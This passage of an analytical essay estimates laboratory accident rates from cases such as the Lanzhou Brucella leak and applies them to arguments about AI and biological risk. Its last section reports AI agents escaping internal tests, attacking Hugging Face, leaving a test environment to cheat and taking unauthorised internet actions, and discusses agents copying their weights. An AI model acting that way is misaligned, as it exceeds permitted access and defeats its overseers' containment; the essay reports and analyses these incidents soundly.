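Canada requires its licensed laboratories to report exposures, so it can publish a measured rate. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 confirmed incidents, or 3.8 per 100 active licences. They led to two suspected infections, or about 0.2 per 100 licences. A laboratory exposure is very different from a community release, but estimating a failure rate for vaccine plants would require this kind of record.

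One estimate in current use is a 0.3% chance of a release per high-containment laboratory per year. The biosecurity researcher Lynn Klotz derived it from accidents reported between 2003 and 2017, and *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) quotes it. The paper also quotes a 15.8% chance of a community release within five years for 14 laboratories working on bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals. The two figures do not quite agree. Fourteen laboratories over five years make 70 laboratory-years, and at 0.3% a year the chance would be 19%. The 15.8% implies a rate of about 0.25% a year.

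Cohen and colleagues' model starts after an infection has happened. They simulated a network of 1,000 people, including 20 laboratory workers, and infected one worker with a virus resembling the original SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, at least 50 people caught the virus within 100 days in 42% of the simulations. Testing workers once a week reduced that share to between 20% and 30%, depending on the accuracy of the test and the delay before isolation.

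Neither number applies to Lanzhou. The 0.3% describes research laboratories, not plants that grow bacteria in aerated tanks and discharge the waste gas outdoors. The 42% depends on person-to-person spread, which is very rare for Brucella. The 0.3% falls inside the hypothetical range of 0.013% to 2.8% for Brucella plants, but that range is wide enough to include very different rates too.

### A forecast that leaves Lanzhou out

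The same arithmetic can forecast pandemics that start by accident from research or similar activities. One simple forecast, for the ten years from 2024, begins with the number of such pandemics so far. That is one if only the 1977 influenza counts, or two if Covid-19, whose origin is disputed, also counts.

Nobody has measured how much risky research is done, so the forecast relies on three substitutes: the accidents that Manheim and Lewis list, the construction of level 4 laboratories, and the number of virology papers. All three grew by roughly 2.5% a year. The model starts with almost no assumption about the rate of pandemics per unit of research, updates on the one or two that have happened, and projects the same growth forward. With one past pandemic, it gives an expected 1.2 pandemics over the decade and a 56% chance of at least one. With two, the figures are 2.1 and 76%.

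These percentages are probably too high. The model assumes that a unit of research is as dangerous now as in the 1970s, although biosafety has presumably improved. Using only the record up to 1977, the model puts the chance of two or more accidental pandemics by the present day at more than 90%, but only one is widely accepted.

The Lanzhou leak would not change the forecast. It caused no pandemic, so it adds nothing to the count of one or two, and the accident list stops in 2016. Excluding the leak is right for a forecast of pandemics, but it also means that the leak doesn't support the 56% figure, which in turn can't be used to judge the safety of vaccine plants.

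### Accidents that never come to light

Choosing the reference class after the accident pushes the estimated failure rate up, while unreported accidents push it down. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

The Lanzhou leak nearly went unreported. It came to light three months late, at a veterinary institute whose staff and students knew the disease and could get tested. If it had instead infected a farming village downwind, the villagers might well have blamed their own sheep. If most leaks of this kind come to light only when they infect people who can recognize the disease and get tested, then only a small fraction are ever discovered.

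Manheim and Lewis explain why the people responsible for accidents seldom disclose them. Workers expect blame, laboratories may lose funding, and governments worry about their reputations. Dhawan and colleagues describe a failure similar to Cutter's at a second polio vaccine maker, Wyeth, whose product caused 37 cases of polio. The report on the Wyeth failure stayed confidential, even from public health authorities. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

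The known total also depends on how thoroughly people search. An earlier review of the medical database PubMed had found only three of the 71 events that Manheim and Lewis collected. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, identified 250 reports and 712 infected people for 2000 to 2024. Blacksell and colleagues found 94 reports and 309 people for a period only three years shorter.

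None of these comparisons gives the fraction *p* needed for the correction, because undisclosed accidents are missing from every list. Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total from the overlap between two lists, but only if the lists are independent. Accident lists are not, because their compilers take entries from one another and a notorious accident is likely to appear in all of them.

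A death in Siberia in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an accident even happened. An employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute reportedly broke a test tube of plague bacteria on 25 September. On 2 October, The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026) cited media reports and a regional leader as saying that plague had killed the worker. Pro-government outlets soon deleted similar reports, according to Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026).

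Russian health officials deny that the anti-plague institute employee's death was linked to her work. They said that expanded testing of her samples found no microorganism connected with her job, and that nearly 5,000 laboratory tests found no dangerous pathogens (Du 2026, *Russian anti-plague institute employee dies of pneumonia of unknown etiology*). The head of the World Health Organization called for full transparency.

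The tests on her contacts cannot settle the question. In an interview for *A Russian Lab Worker's Death Has Sparked Plague Fears* (Öz, 2026), an immunologist pointed out that contacts could stay healthy either because doctors isolated a plague patient early or because the patient never had plague. An organism from the patient would be better evidence, because investigators could compare its genome with those of the institute's strains.

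On 27 October, *Russia's plague lab mystery* (Young, 2026) compared the case with past laboratory accidents. Officials had not yet disclosed what caused the pneumonia, or why they reportedly responded by placing about 200 people under quarantine or observation.

Anyone counting laboratory-acquired infections should give two totals, one with the Irkutsk case and one without. On present evidence, the case does not belong in a count of community releases, because no infection is known among the woman's contacts.

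## Applying the estimate to arguments about AI and biological risk

Writers on AI and biological risk rarely mention the Lanzhou leak, but it could inform three of their arguments: that AI will lead to more laboratory accidents, that AI will help people make pathogens on purpose, and that AI companies will fail to contain their own systems. The leak is most relevant to the first argument, though it bears on only one of the three numbers needed to make it.

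### Who cites Lanzhou

The sources that do name the leak tend to be about laboratory accidents in general. *Timeline of lab leaks* describes it as the largest industrial laboratory accident in the history of infectious disease. Dhawan and colleagues use it as one of seven case studies from which they draw 33 warning signs that an outbreak began in a laboratory, such as an unusual strain or a delay in informing the public. They find 19 of these signs in the Covid-19 pandemic. They aim to recognise an accident after it has happened, which doesn't require knowing how often accidents happen.

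Arguments about catastrophic risk usually draw on accidents older and deadlier than Lanzhou. The list in 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* includes the 1977 influenza, a 1978 smallpox death in Britain, Sverdlovsk, and the possible exposure of dozens of US government workers to anthrax in 2014. A Hoover Institution paper on biosecurity also cites the smallpox death and Sverdlovsk. The summary of *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that policymakers have underrated the risk from well-intentioned scientists, but does not mention Lanzhou.

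The omission is reasonable, since the leak caused no known deaths and could not have started a pandemic. Bill Drexel of CNAS told Heath (2024), in *Don't fear AI-driven "biosurveillance," experts say*, that China's state-led pushes to overtake other countries' technology have a long history of ending in tragedy. Lanzhou does not clearly fit this pattern, because the plant was an established manufacturer making familiar vaccines, and officials published nothing that links the expired disinfectant to a rush.

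### More biological work, more accidents

If AI makes biology faster and cheaper, more people will run more experiments on dangerous pathogens, and accidents will become more common even if each experiment is as safe as before. The journalist Alison Young argues, without reference to AI, that more laboratories and more experiments give a rare event more chances to occur (80,000 Hours Podcast, *Alison Young on how top labs have jeopardised public health*, 2023). *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* adds that faster research would bring people closer to knowing how to build far worse pathogens.

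The risk of an accidental pandemic can be written as a product of three terms:

annual pandemic risk = facilities × escape rate × chance that an escape spreads

Suppose that 50 laboratories work with potential pandemic pathogens, meaning pathogens that could spread widely and cause serious disease. Each has a 0.5% chance of an escape per year, and one escape in ten starts a pandemic. The product is 50 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.025, or 2.5% a year, which comes to about 22% over ten years. (Strictly, the product is the expected number of pandemics, but at this size that is almost the same as the chance of one.)

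AI could change any of the terms, and the changes could cancel out:

| Hypothetical case | Facilities | Escape rate per year | Chance of spread | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 0.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| AI doubles the number of laboratories | 100 | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
| AI also halves the escape rate | 100 | 0.25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| AI doubles the laboratories, but faster detection limits spread | 100 | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
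| Brucella plants instead of virus laboratories | 50 | 0.5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The number of facilities is probably rising. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, a former senior health official in the Trump administration said that more laboratories now do this kind of research, regardless of AI. Nobody has a full count, and after unauthorised laboratories were found in Las Vegas and in Reedley, California, Lawfare (2026) argued that US policymakers have little idea how many others exist. AI might also speed up work inside existing laboratories, which would add danger by raising the escape rate per facility without changing the number of facilities.

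The escape rate could rise for other reasons too. The former official told Axios that AI makes people with limited experience more likely to succeed at experiments, and such people may be worse at containing what they make. CNAS warns that automated laboratories could fail in the same ways as other complex automated systems, and that competition for investment could reward speed over safety.

AI could also lower the rate by monitoring equipment and catching lapses. Lanzhou is a reason to be cautious about this. The plant used expired disinfectant, which ordinary stock-control software can flag, and a plant that neglects such simple checks may not use AI monitoring either.

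As for the third term, AI could help public health agencies stop an escape from spreading. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. Harvard's Belfer Center expects AI-assisted monitoring of wastewater and air to shorten the time between the first sign of an outbreak and the response.

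On the other side, AI might help researchers create pathogens that spread more easily. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then validated in the laboratory. However, researchers have used AI models to generate 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

The Lanzhou leak is evidence only about the escape rate. People rarely pass Brucella to each other, so the leak can't be used to estimate the chance that an escape spreads, and a leak at one plant isn't evidence of how many facilities there are or will be. The escape rate estimated from it is also very imprecise. The 0.5% in the example is the estimate for the ten imaginary vaccine plants, and its range of 0.013% to 2.8% would by itself put the annual pandemic risk anywhere from about 0.06% to 14%. Combining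 an escape rate from Brucella plants with the spread of influenza also doesn't describe any real facility.

Escape rates can differ greatly between kinds of work. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) multiplies similar terms to estimate the prior probability that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. It puts the chance of a leak at 10% a year or more for a project on SARS-like coronaviruses at biosafety level 2, a fairly low level of containment. That is 20 times the rate in the example above. The 10% figure might be right for one risky project, but it can't be the general rate, because if all 50 hypothetical laboratories leaked that often, they would start a pandemic every two years on average, which hasn't happened.

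In August 2026 Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to Covid-19, gave this argument a more specific form. Jha told Axios that the scenario he worries about most is "an accidental release from a deliberate program", more than a state choosing to use a biological weapon. (Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.)

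A secret weapons programme might add only a few facilities, but the chance of a release at each one and the harm from each release could be much larger, because the programme has no outside inspectors and may select pathogens for the harm they do. Sverdlovsk is the obvious precedent. Lanzhou is weaker evidence because it was a licensed civilian plant, though it shows that a plant with a clean inspection record can still have a release.

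More work with dangerous pathogens probably means more accidents, other things being equal, but how much AI would add is unknown. Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, note that biological research is growing in amount and scope, while few data exist on how often accidents happen or how much harm they do. The Lanzhou leak can't show any effect of AI because it happened in 2019, before laboratories used chatbots or AI agents. Showing an effect would require comparing accident rates before and after laboratories adopted these tools.

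### Help for malicious or untrained people

80,000 Hours considers a disastrous accident more likely than a mass attack, but suspects that deliberate misuse is the greater danger overall. An attacker can choose a worse pathogen, release it where it will do the most harm, and try again.

An industrial accident rate is very weak evidence about the risk of a biological attack using AI. It measures how often people who are trying to contain a pathogen fail, as the staff at the Lanzhou plant did. The risk of an attack depends on how many people want to carry one out and on uplift, meaning how much more they can do with AI than with other tools such as the internet. The leak does show that airborne bacteria can infect thousands of people, but those bacteria came from a factory with trained staff and industrial tanks, which an untrained attacker doesn't have.

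GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes how future AI could help such an attacker identify viruses that could cause epidemics, learn laboratory skills, and plan an attack. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. Chan and colleagues also describe a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

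The best evidence on physical laboratory work is much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory and were trained only in safety and the use of AI. Their tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

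Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, an early task, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group. Chance could explain that difference. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

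This trial does not prove that AI gives no uplift. It had only nine successes in total, so the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That probably rules out a very large effect for novices using mid-2025 models, but it is much weaker evidence about people with some training or models released since.

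Newer models do well on knowledge tests, but these tests also leave practical ability unmeasured. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam among the best performers on the Virology Capabilities Test. The evaluation used only the 107 text questions and left out 172 that need images. The report cautions that the test does not measure success in the laboratory or how much a model improves a user's performance.

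Developers' risk ratings can also change quickly. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, researchers from several institutions concluded in a December 2024 review that current models posed no immediate biological risk, citing an OpenAI test among other evidence. By April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its assessment. Such ratings are judgements about what a model might enable, and an accident rate from a vaccine plant can't confirm or refute them.

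The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Axios that AI can't get around the need for physical checking. Jha agrees that there are many barriers, but asks how likely it is that nobody will succeed in the next five years, given how many people are working on these things. The answer depends on the number of serious attempts and each one's chance of success. If 100 groups each had a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success would be 63%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 10%. The Lanzhou leak doesn't help estimate either the number of attempts or their chance of success, but uplift research can help narrow down the chance of success, and intelligence agencies may know something about the number of attempts.

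### Containment at AI companies

The third argument treats an AI developer as a hazardous facility. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses Sverdlovsk and other disasters to argue that organisations can cause catastrophes without anyone intending harm. If a military laboratory with strong reasons to be careful could release anthrax, AI companies, which understand their technology less well, should expect accidents too. Lanzhou would strengthen this argument a little, because it is more recent and involved an ordinary business with regulators and customers.

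AI developers have now had containment failures too. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI said its models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal test, as described in AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic disclosed similar breaches. *Sovereign Agents* (Hayum, 2026) also lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies whose agents escaped from cybersecurity tests.

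Some of these failures resemble the lapse at Lanzhou. MINT's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes a case at Irregular, a company that tests AI models, where a configuration error connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet. Staff relied on a safeguard that wasn't working, much as the plant relied on its disinfectant. The OpenAI case is less similar. According to The National Interest (2026), people had deliberately reduced the model's safety limits for the test and given the agents a tool that let them reach the internet. Those were design decisions, whereas using expired disinfectant was presumably an oversight.

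In both the Lanzhou and OpenAI cases, the public first learned of the problem from those it affected. In Lanzhou, these were the students who tested positive. In the OpenAI case, it was Hugging Face, which announced the attack before OpenAI explained it, though OpenAI may already have known.

The AI companies have a better record on disclosure so far. OpenAI identified its models as the source within days, and Irregular notified the affected parties and began writing a paper on containment. Officials in Lanzhou confirmed thousands of positive tests only after Caixin reported them. But the comparison includes only AI incidents that somebody disclosed, and the total number is unknown, as it is for laboratory accidents.

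The analogy fails most clearly because an AI agent can search for a gap in its containment and exploit it, whereas the Brucella in the plant's exhaust went wherever the wind carried it. OpenAI's models, for example, left their test environment in order to cheat. A safeguard that holds against one model may therefore fail against a more capable one, even if staff are just as careful, and a failure rate from a vaccine plant cannot account for this.

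Software can also be copied, so an agent that copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to outside computers could keep running after its developer shut down the original. For such an agent, a contagious virus would be a closer parallel than Brucella. The agents in the OpenAI case did not copy themselves, and Hyperdimensional's *On the loose* notes that staff could have switched off the computers they ran on. That made the incident easier to stop than the Lanzhou leak, where nobody could recall the bacteria once they had left the building.

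AI containment failures are also easier to count. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, or 8%, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to MINT. The denominator here is the number of runs, while nobody has a denominator for Lanzhou, and researchers can repeat the test on each new model. But the rate comes from one hacking test, so it doesn't show how often agents would take such actions in everyday use. It also depends heavily on the model, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.
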